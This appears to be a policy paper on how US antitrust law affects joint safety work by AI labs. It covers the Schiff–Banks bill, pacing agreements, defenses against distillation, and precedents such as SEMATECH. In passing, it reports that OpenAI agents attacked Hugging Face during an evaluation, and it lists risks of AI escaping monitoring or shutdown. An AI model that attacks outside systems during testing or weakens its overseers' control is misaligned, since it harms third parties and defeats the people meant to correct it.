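The per se rule would spare private plaintiffs from proving harm to the whole market, but to win damages they must still prove a loss of their own. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so it may be the more realistic aim. The plaintiffs could also argue that the pact caused Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model, but Anthropic would answer that it decided alone.

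The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits of the complaint by early December 2026.

### Has the fear of liability stopped joint work?

Antitrust law can discourage agreements that it would not forbid, because even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against. As Felstead describes it, a lab's general counsel would see that the company might win, but only after years of litigation.

The most direct evidence that this worry changes behavior is Meserole's testimony about the Frontier Model Forum. He said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. In a 2024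 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious legal teams would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts at other companies.

These sources have an interest in the answer. The Forum's members could gain from an exemption, and the article's authors advised on the Senate bill that would create one. A company that doesn't want to share its work with competitors may also use its lawyers' advice as an excuse. The article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs from cooperating.

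The labs have managed a fair amount of cooperation without an exemption. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, and it runs a fund for independent safety research. In a joint evaluation that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models. Bloomberg Law also reported that labs share signs of distillation, which is hard to reconcile with *Just Security*'s unqualified claim that American companies are not working together against distillation. The report fits better with Meserole's testimony, since members could exchange warning signs without planning a joint response.

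Nearly all of this work belongs in the low-risk rows of the table. The labs have done much less with unreleased models and agreed delays. Legal caution could explain this pattern, but so could secrecy, because unreleased models and release plans are among the labs' most valuable secrets. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept the 2025 tests to public models, but secrecy would explain that about as well.

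Distillation is a better test because the labs have a commercial interest in cooperating. Each lab loses when a Chinese company copies its model, and none gives up much by helping the others prevent it. If they won't discuss countermeasures, fear of antitrust law is a fairly good explanation, and a better one than rivalry. So the fear has probably narrowed and slowed joint work, though it clearly has not stopped it.

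There is almost no evidence on whether antitrust law has deterred labs from agreeing to pauses. No lab is publicly known to have negotiated a pause and then dropped it on legal advice. An exemption would remove the legal risk, but the labs would still need some way to check on one another.

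## What would the Schiff–Banks bill allow?

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on July 23, 2026, would let rival AI companies agree to delay a dangerous model or stop training one. They would have to notify the Justice Department first but would not need its permission. The bill would also protect the exchange of safety information, but labs can probably share much of that legally already, so the provision on delays would change the law more. The sponsors have said little about that provision and have presented the bill mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

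### The six covered risks

The bill protects joint work only if it concerns a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It defines six, all of them things that AI has the potential to do or undergo:

1. A covered nation, or an organization it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
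3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely and significant effect on security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of developers, users, auditors or governments to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is open to unauthorized access, including copying and distillation, that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits a covered nation.

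The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Just Security explains.

The items on control and self-improvement cover much more than espionage. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would probably count as a loss of control, and the bill could also cover Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A potential for harm is enough, so companies would not have to wait for an accident. But the list leaves out fraud, biased decisions and chatbots that encourage self-harm, so the bill would not protect labs that agreed to hold back a companion chatbot for teenagers.

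### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend its engineers to another for a safety test. A company that receives such help could use it only for security and would need reasonable internal controls against other uses.

A separate clause protects agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This covers every pacing agreement discussed so far, including a halt in training. Limits on testing can also improve safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so labs might want to agree not to run such tests on machines connected to the internet.

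In June, Representative Bob Latta, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered an earlier draft as an amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). That draft protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The July bill also expressly protects the agreement itself, which matters because Section 1 applies to agreements.

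The bill would also ease the problem Felstead identified, which is that the features that make a pause credible help prove that an agreement exists. Labs that used the exemption would openly admit that they had an agreement and defend its purpose, so they could write down what triggers a pause and who inspects whom without giving a plaintiff much new evidence. But the bill doesn't require them to do any of this, nor does it require an outside tester, a time limit or a failed safety test. Labs would not have to let smaller developers join.

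### Notice without approval

Before starting a joint delay, the companies must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. There is no waiting period, so the delay could start the same day. The department does not approve or reject the plan, and its silence would not protect the companies if someone sued them later.

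The department must keep the notice from the public and may use it only in connection with an injunction, so it apparently could not use the notice as evidence in a criminal case. Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of how a model could attack a power grid might help an attacker. But the bill also hides the names of the companies and the dates of the delay, and a customer would need both to tell that an agreement had delayed a product.

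The June draft also required notice to the Federal Trade Commission and let the commission seek injunctions. The July bill gives it neither role.

### Proving the purpose

To qualify for the exemption, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition allows other purposes to make up an "insubstantial part" of the action. The requirement concerns purposes rather than effects, so two labs that hold back dangerous models would not lose the exemption just because they earn more from their old ones in the meantime. They could lose it if they chose the length of the delay to protect that income.

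The test is hardest to apply to distillation. A lab that stops a Chinese company from copying its model protects both national security and its own revenue. The bill doesn't explain how to measure each motive's share of the purpose, so a lenient judge might excuse almost any mixture. If a strict judge decided that the commercial motive was more than insubstantial, the bill would fail in the case its sponsors talk about most.

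The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that is sued would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Unlike agency guidance, the defense would work against private plaintiffs. But proof of motive usually depends on internal emails and testimony, so judges would seldom be able to dismiss these cases early. A company would have a much better chance of winning but could still face years of litigation.

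A company that proves its purpose does not have to show that the delay was necessary or as short as possible, and a court would not weigh the harm to competition. The June draft denied companies immunity if either agency determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", but the July bill has no such check.

### Bans that apply only to information exchange

According to the one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), likewise described the bill as explicitly prohibiting them. But the bill's text preserves those bans, and one on exchanging price or cost information, only for subsection (a)(1), which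 covers sharing information and assistance. No such list applies to subsection (a)(2), which covers delays. The June draft had the same gap, so it was not a last-minute mistake.

The gap may not matter much for price fixing, because an agreement on prices is not a delay or a limit on AI, so the exemption would not cover it anyway. It matters more for market allocation and boycotts, because companies can carry these out by limiting where they deploy their models and who may use them. One lab might agree to keep its models out of hospitals if another kept its own out of banks, on the theory that an attack would then do less damage. Several labs might jointly refuse to supply a startup because they considered its security weak.

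Those labs would still have to prove their purpose, and most judges would probably see the deal over hospitals and banks as a way to divide customers. But when Congress includes words in one clause and omits them from the next, courts often presume the omission was deliberate. So the labs could argue that Congress meant to allow such arrangements whenever the security purpose was real.

There may be a good reason for the omission. Labs might agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, to slow distillation. A plaintiff could call that a boycott of everyone else, and a flat ban on boycotts might make it illegal. Congress could instead ban market allocation outright and allow joint refusals to supply only when they rest on published security criteria that apply equally to competitors and customers.

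### How the foreign objection enters the bill

Because the covered risks include AI development by China, American labs could cooperate to counter it. The same definition gives the government a way to stop a pause that helps China. Even if the companies have proved their good faith, the Attorney General may obtain an injunction by showing that their agreement is "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks. The court would then have to decide whether the loss outweighs the safety gained, which is the last premise of the free-rider objection.

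The June draft did not contain this test. It also listed threats from covered nations fifth among the six risks and did not mention distillation there. Over the next five weeks the drafters moved those threats to the top of the list, added distillation and gave the Attorney General the new ground for an injunction.

The test counts only security risks. If American customers switched to a cheap Chinese model during a pause, the lost sales would matter only if they helped a covered nation create one of the six risks. It is also unclear whether every Chinese developer would count. The first risk concerns a covered nation and organizations that it owns, controls or directs, so the Attorney General might have to prove that a private company such as Moonshot AI fits that description.

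Private plaintiffs could not use the test, so it would apply only if the Attorney General chose to sue. The judge would then have to compare the chance of, say, a cyberattack with the danger of faster Chinese progress, and the bill offers no method for doing so.

### A three-month delay, from notice to injunction

Suppose two American labs find in March that their new models can discover and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. Both had planned to release their models on April 1 but now want to wait until July 1, while the software's makers fix the flaws.

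The labs can compare test results immediately, without notifying anyone. Each needs controls that keep the other's results away from its product and sales teams. Before April 1, they send the Justice Department a notice that names the risk (an offensive cyber weapon) and the restriction (no general release of either model for three months). The delay can begin on schedule even if nobody at the department has read the notice.

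In May a subscriber learns of the agreement and sues for treble damages. The labs claim the exemption as a defense and have to prove their motives. Test results and dated repair records would help them, but an email in which a sales manager welcomes three more months of income from the old model would weaken their case. If the defense fails, the court treats the delay like any other agreement between competitors, probably as a limit on output. If it succeeds, the subscriber gets nothing, however much the delay cost customers.

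The Attorney General could also sue. Suppose a lab directed by the Chinese government is five months behind, which is within Meserole's estimate, and will publish a model with the same hacking skills on September 1. The delay would leave American power companies two months, instead of five, to find and repair flaws in their systems using the new American models. The Attorney General could argue that this makes a successful attack more likely.

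The labs could weaken this argument by giving power companies access during the delay. Anthropic did something similar when it gave trusted partners a preview of its Mythos model to strengthen their defenses. If the Chinese lab needs to distill the American models to catch up, delaying their release would delay its own model too. The government would have a stronger case against a three-month halt in training, which could cut the lead itself from five months to two.

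The Attorney General might not achieve much by winning. A full trial would probably last longer than the delay, so the government would need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The order could end the agreement, but either lab could still choose on its own to withhold its model. If the government won only because the delay raised overall risk, the labs would also keep their defense against claims for damages, since the bill withdraws the exemption only for the injunction.

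### Supporters, critics and Congress

The sponsors' main reason for the bill is distillation. Schiff's summary cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Banks said China was "working every day to steal our technology". The joint announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), also mentions delays, but only in deploying "high-risk" models. The bill also covers training and development, and it does not use the term "high-risk".

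The bill has an unusual coalition of supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers in the two announcements, and none of the supporters quoted there mentions delaying a model. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative policy group, acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill kept that risk small. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passed the bill and labs still shared little, antitrust law would seem a weaker explanation for their caution.

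Just Security makes the fullest case for protecting delays, such as staged releases and longer government reviews. It calls abuse "highly unlikely" because companies must prove good faith and the government can seek injunctions. It does not discuss the bill's failure to ban market allocation and boycotts in delay agreements.

Critics have mostly attacked exemptions in general. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, which did not ask about this bill, warned that new technology could soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. That criticism fits this bill fairly well, because it has no expiry date. Cruz and Hawley also rejected exemptions in general terms in September, but at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which has to consider the bill.

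The information clause may be more likely to pass than the one on delays. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security, but the administration later dismissed the request for an exemption that would allow a slowdown. Congress could pass the information clause without the one on delays.

It would also be wise to write out the definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity". The bill now takes them from the 2015 cybersecurity law, whose temporary extension was due to end in December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. If that law lapsed, a court could probably still use the old definitions, but companies would have less legal certainty.

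The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee with Banks as its only listed cosponsor, according to wtfvote.us's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). The House version, H.R. 9914, has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026.

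## What other legal routes to joint safety work exist?

Labs can do some joint safety work without the Schiff–Banks bill. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they can legally cooperate more than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and sharing information, but labs that want a pacing agreement have far fewer options. Of the routes below that are open now, only the Defense Production Act could plausibly protect such an agreement, and only if the president wanted it. Congress could also order a slowdown itself, and the labs would then not need an agreement.

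| Route | What it covers | Time needed | Whom it binds | Could it protect a pacing agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or advisory opinion | One proposed plan | Often months | Only the agency that wrote it, and loosely | Very unlikely |
| New federal guidelines | Common types of joint work | Unknown; the inquiry began in February 2026 | The two federal agencies, loosely | Not under the main proposals |
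| 2015 cybersecurity law | Sharing threat information and defenses | None | Enforcers, courts and private plaintiffs | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A plan for national defense that the government starts | Almost five months in 2020 | Enforcers, courts and private plaintiffs | Possibly |
| A law that requires the slowdown | Whatever Congress chooses | Unknown | Every developer the law covers | Yes, because no agreement is needed |

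### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department answers in a business review letter, which states only its present intention and doesn't rule out a change. The Federal Trade Commission's equivalent is an advisory opinion.

The procedure works best for a plan with clear limits. *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, by the research group International Center for Law & Economics, gives the example of Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' 5G patents together. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that the platform was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. Two AI labs could similarly ask the department to review a plan to test each other's unreleased models, and describe the controls that would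 keep launch dates from their sales teams.

Just Security objects that these answers often take months, which is too slow for an urgent risk. But the agencies can work faster. In a joint antitrust statement during the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They could make the same promise to AI labs without action by Congress.

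The department reviews only proposed conduct, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cannot get a letter about the joint work they have already done. It normally publishes the request and its reply, though companies can ask it to withhold sensitive details.

A request to approve a pause would almost certainly fail. One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to accept less competition in exchange for more safety, and that the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers arguably forbids it. If so, the department could approve a pause only if it found little harm to competition, which would be hard to show if the leading labs all stopped at once.

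### The guidelines that nobody has replaced

Guidelines can help many companies at once, without a separate request for each plan. Under the general safety zone in the guidelines issued in 2000, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market. The zone excluded agreements that were illegal per se. When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they argued that such zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes and that the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI.

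On February 23, 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that the previous administration had withdrawn them "entirely out of spite and resentment". In its announcement, the FTC suggested topics such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing, but not AI safety. Several groups, including the research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, raised AI safety anyway.

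The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked for a safe harbor for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity that would cover failures such as hallucinations as well as attacks by outsiders. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still in effect, but the institute considers it too narrow because it focuses on technical data such as the internet addresses attackers use. AI labs also need to tell one another about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and deliberately corrupted training data.

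The institute borrowed the limits of its safe harbor from Abbott (2026), *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, would protect joint research, common safety tests and technical standards. He would not protect naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the project's purpose, or rules that shut out rivals without a technical reason. A shared test for biological weapons knowledge would qualify. A promise to stop selling probably would not, unless the labs could show that a real research project needed it.

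ICLE wants the agencies to restore the 20% limit and adopt a 25% limit for joint research and development, as the European Union has done. Companies that outgrew the limit would have two years to adjust. Two startups with 12% and 11% of a market would exceed the general 20% limit but could still do research together under the 25% limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together exceed both limits on almost any definition of the market, so these market-share safe harbors would do little for the labs whose models cause the most concern. Even small labs could not use them for a pause that a court would treat as illegal per se.

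The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Labs with a specific testing plan could take that as an invitation to present it.

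### The 2015 cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, or help one another prevent or investigate attacks, for cybersecurity purposes. They don't have to notify anyone or wait for approval.

AI labs can probably use this law when a model is involved in an ordinary hack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could have told its competitors which software flaws the agents exploited. But Just Security argues that the law does not cover the main risks from AI, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, does not threaten a computer system.

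Distillation is a harder case because the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A lab that copies a model through ordinary paid accounts may do little more than that, though the argument for coverage would be stronger if it used fake identities or stolen passwords. Even if distillation qualifies, the exemption covers only information and assistance, so it would not protect an agreement to delay a model.

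The law is in force as of December 5, 2026, but only until December 11. It already lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Senate is deadlocked because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs its homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). So even a popular exemption can be hard to keep in force if it has an expiry date.

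### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get the supplies it needed. Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against federal antitrust claims and similar state claims. A company loses this defense if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

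The procedure gives the government much more control than the Schiff–Banks bill would:

1. The president, or a senior official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten the national defense.
2. The government invites companies to consult and runs the meetings. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman monitor the process.
3. The official in charge certifies that the proposed agreement is necessary.
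4. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
5. The government publishes the agreement, which can last up to five years before it needs renewal.

President Trump delegated this power for the COVID-19 response on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then worked out an agreement with industry on making and distributing medical supplies. The agreement took effect on August 17 and let competitors discuss shortages and decide together where supplies should go, subject to more detailed plans that the government had to approve. The process took almost five months, which is slow for a disease that was already spreading and probably too slow for a newly discovered danger in an AI model. The labs could avoid this delay by negotiating the agreement in advance and leaving only its activation for later.

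Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does not explicitly require an agreement to increase production. The act's definition of national defense includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government could argue that it covers a joint delay of models able to attack power grids. But a court would be considering a new use of the law, because the pandemic agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them, while a pause would keep a product from customers.

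The foreign free-rider objection would come up before the agreement began. An official would have to certify that holding back American models was necessary for national defense, and opponents would reply that the delay helped China. The Trump administration has dismissed the labs' request for an exemption, so it is unlikely to sponsor a pause. A later president could sponsor one without a new statute, which is the main attraction of section 708 for supporters of pacing.

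Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the rest of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew it for five years, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 708 would remain in force if the other parts lapsed, but those parts include the act's definitions, such as that of national defense, and without them the legal basis for a new agreement would be less certain.

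### Why a legal requirement is different

In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court explained why companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Landlords had argued that a city limit on rents was a form of price fixing. The Court held that the city had imposed the limit by itself, so landlords could all charge the same maximum rent without conspiring in violation of Section 1.

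A statute could bar any company from training a model above a certain size until an independent evaluator had approved its safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic might then stop on the same day, but each would be following the law, so a customer who sued would have no agreement to challenge. The labs could also lobby for such a law together. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to persuade the government to pass laws, even ones that would limit competition.

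The government has already restricted AI models without relying on an agreement between labs. Just Security reports that the executive branch put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because it was worried about their capabilities. Anthropic did not need an antitrust exemption to comply.

A government request does not offer the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the plan and approved it, but the Court held that officials could not grant immunity without authority from Congress. OpenAI could limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request without antitrust risk because it could make that decision alone. If several labs agreed with one another to grant such requests, or made any side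 deal based on the White House accord, the government's approval would not protect them.

A mandate would leave some antitrust risk, because Section 1 would still apply if the labs agreed to wait longer than the law required. Congress would also have to set the pace itself or have an agency do it. If Congress told the labs to choose a safe pace together, it would need to exempt their discussions, which would reopen the argument over exemptions.

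A mandate would limit free-riding at home more than an exemption would, because it would bind SpaceXAI and any startup that did not want to join. A rule on releases could also cover Chinese companies that sell their models in the United States, though it would be hard to enforce against a model that Americans can download from abroad. One expert in the Chamber's survey preferred advance regulation to an exemption because the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first. But regulation needs a majority in Congress, and the Senate's talks on AI safety legislation stalled in September.

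### State, private and foreign claims

State attorneys general do not have to follow the federal agencies. In the case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the Justice Department agreed to a proposed settlement with another large landlord while a federal court let a group of states pursue their own claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A favorable review letter might influence the judge in a private suit such as *Buist v. Anthropic*, but it would not be binding there either.

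Congress can close both gaps. Section 708 expressly provides a defense under state antitrust law, and the 2015 cybersecurity law also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

Congress cannot exempt companies from foreign competition law. The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition in its market, even if the companies made them elsewhere. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice applied this rule to foreign producers that had coordinated their prices to European customers. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that was exempt from American antitrust law. The court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because American law allowed such cartels but did not require them. An antitrust exemption for AI labs would also allow agreements without requiring them, so it would not protect the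 labs from European law.

The labs would find it hard to keep Europe out of a pause. If they delayed a model everywhere else but released it in Europe, people could still misuse it and competitors could still distill it. If they delayed it in Europe too, they would be carrying out the agreement there, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide annual sales for antitrust violations. The EU's exemption for joint research has a 25% market-share limit, which the leading labs would probably exceed, and it generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output or sales.

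European law allows some restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the agreement is no more restrictive than necessary. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, though the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. According to the headline of Law360's September report, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk, which does not suggest much sympathy for a pause.

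British law has similar rules. They cover agreements that companies carry out in the United Kingdom and, since 2025, agreements made abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if it joined a research pause, it would carry out part of the agreement in Britain.

An American law that required the pause would put the labs in a better position in the European Union and Britain than one that only allowed it. The labs could argue that they had no choice, and there would be a conflict between American and European law, which the European court did not find in *Wood Pulp*. They would be safest if the European Union and Britain required the same pause.

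## Do the 1984 research-cooperation law and SEMATECH support an exemption?

Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, which makes it legally safer for competitors to do research together. The act is still in force, and AI labs could use it now for shared safety tests. But it is a poor precedent for a pacing agreement, because Congress wanted American companies to move faster and left out agreements that restrict what members research, make or sell on their own. The record of SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987, adds little to the case for an exemption either, since nobody has shown that it caused the American chip industry to recover.

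### The fear of Japan

*The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, a 1986 law journal comment by Wright, describes the economic worries surrounding the law's passage. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980, and by 1984 its current account deficit, a broad measure of the trade gap, exceeded $100 billion a year. Chips were a particular worry. In a National Academies volume, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that his colleague Andy Grove spoke of "X curves" because the falling line for American market share crossed the rising Japanese line on a chart. Moore added that by the end of the 1980s American and Japanese chips differed dramatically in quality.

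Members of Congress thought antitrust law was part of the problem. Japan's trade ministry could approve joint research and exempt the participants from antimonopoly law, while American companies that pooled their research risked treble damages. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyers would let its chief executive take that risk. AI labs' lawyers reportedly give similar advice today.

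The antitrust risk to joint research was probably smaller than the lawyers feared. The sponsors said their bill clarified the law rather than revised it. In the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, which extended the act, Congress conceded that companies may have been wrong to think that antitrust law blocked useful joint research. At least one large venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), started before the act existed. The magazine Multinational Monitor (1984) called MCC an unprecedented challenge to antitrust law, but reported that the Justice Department had informally let it go ahead.

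MCC, one of the first ventures to use the 1984 act, was a consortium of electronics companies that did research on computer hardware and software. According to the National Academies, it was largely a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program in artificial intelligence.

The House passed its version of the bill 417 to 0 and the Senate 97 to 0. Representative Carlos Moorhead, a California Republican, told the House that the bill's "overriding purpose" was to help American companies compete abroad, and that every provision should be read with that in mind.

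### What the act protects

The 1984 act is weaker than an exemption, because enforcers and customers can still sue a research venture and win. Congress amended the act in 1993 and renamed it. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993) requires courts to judge covered ventures under the rule of reason instead of condemning them under the per se rule, including when the claims arise under similar state laws. Companies get this protection without notifying the government.

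Companies that notify the government also limit the damages they could owe. A customer who proves a $10 million loss can normally recover $30 million, but only $10 million plus interest and legal costs from a venture that has given notice. To give notice, the companies must file with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming the members and describing the venture's purpose. The agencies don't approve or reject the filing, but they publish the members' names and a general description of the work.

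The act also lets a venture that defeats an antitrust suit recover its legal fees if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. A plaintiff who wins still recovers legal fees, as in other antitrust cases.

The protected activities include basic research, experimental testing of prototypes, and the exchange and analysis of research information. The exclusions matter more for AI. The act does not protect companies that use a venture to:

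- divide a market between them;
- restrict how any member markets or supplies its products;
- restrict production outside the venture;
- restrict a member's other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's results or the secrets that members brought to it;
- exchange information about prices, costs, sales or outside production that the venture does not reasonably need.

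In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production. Members of a production venture get the limit on damages only if its main production facilities are in the United States. Each company that controls a member must also be American, or come from a country that treats American companies no worse than its own in such ventures. The Attorney General had to report every three years, for six years, on how competitive American industry was in the fields where these ventures were most common.

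The nationality condition applies only to production. A contract between OpenAI and a Chinese lab to study a safety problem together could get the same antitrust protection as one between OpenAI and Anthropic, though export controls or other laws might prevent the work.

Congress extended the 1984 law to standards bodies in 2004. An organization that sets voluntary technical standards can claim the rule of reason and single damages if it is open, balances participants' interests, and offers due process and appeals. An AI testing body could try to qualify. But the protection covers only the organization, not the companies that take part, so a lab that helped write an unlawful standard could still owe treble damages.

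### How SEMATECH worked

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, began in August 1987 with 14 American members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Earlier that year, a Defense Department advisory board had warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. The department agreed to pay up to $100 million a year, about half the consortium's budget.

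*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes SEMATECH's rules. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%, so smaller firms complained that they could not afford to join. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it did not restrict members' own research.

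Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away the American operation of a Japanese competitor. Irwin and Klenow identify the competitor as Hitachi, but Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* identifies it as NEC.

SEMATECH originally planned to perfect new production methods in an experimental factory and pass them on to its members, but the plan went badly. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that SEMATECH found it hard to imitate mass production because its charter did not allow it to make commercial products. The members were also spending far more on their own production research than on SEMATECH, and they would not send it their best engineers.

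SEMATECH increased its spending on projects with the companies that supplied chipmakers with machines from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, when its total budget was $233 million. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that two of these projects, both with major suppliers, were behind schedule.

SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. It dropped this rule in 1991 after protests from suppliers and outsiders, but members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months early. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had strayed from its original purpose by giving cash to equipment companies.

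Federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996, by mutual agreement. By then SEMATECH had begun working with foreign companies on a new generation of larger silicon wafers, and in 1999 it became International SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang counted eight American and five foreign members a few years later. The consortium lost its independence in 2015, after Intel, Samsung and TSMC had pulled out or were doing so, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*

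### Did it work?

The economists Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. If it got them to pay for research that no company would fund alone because competitors would benefit too, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share work that each had been doing separately, their spending should have fallen.

They compared research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members, using data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. They adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership was associated with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. For 1991, that came to roughly $300 million, or 9% of the research spending in their sample.

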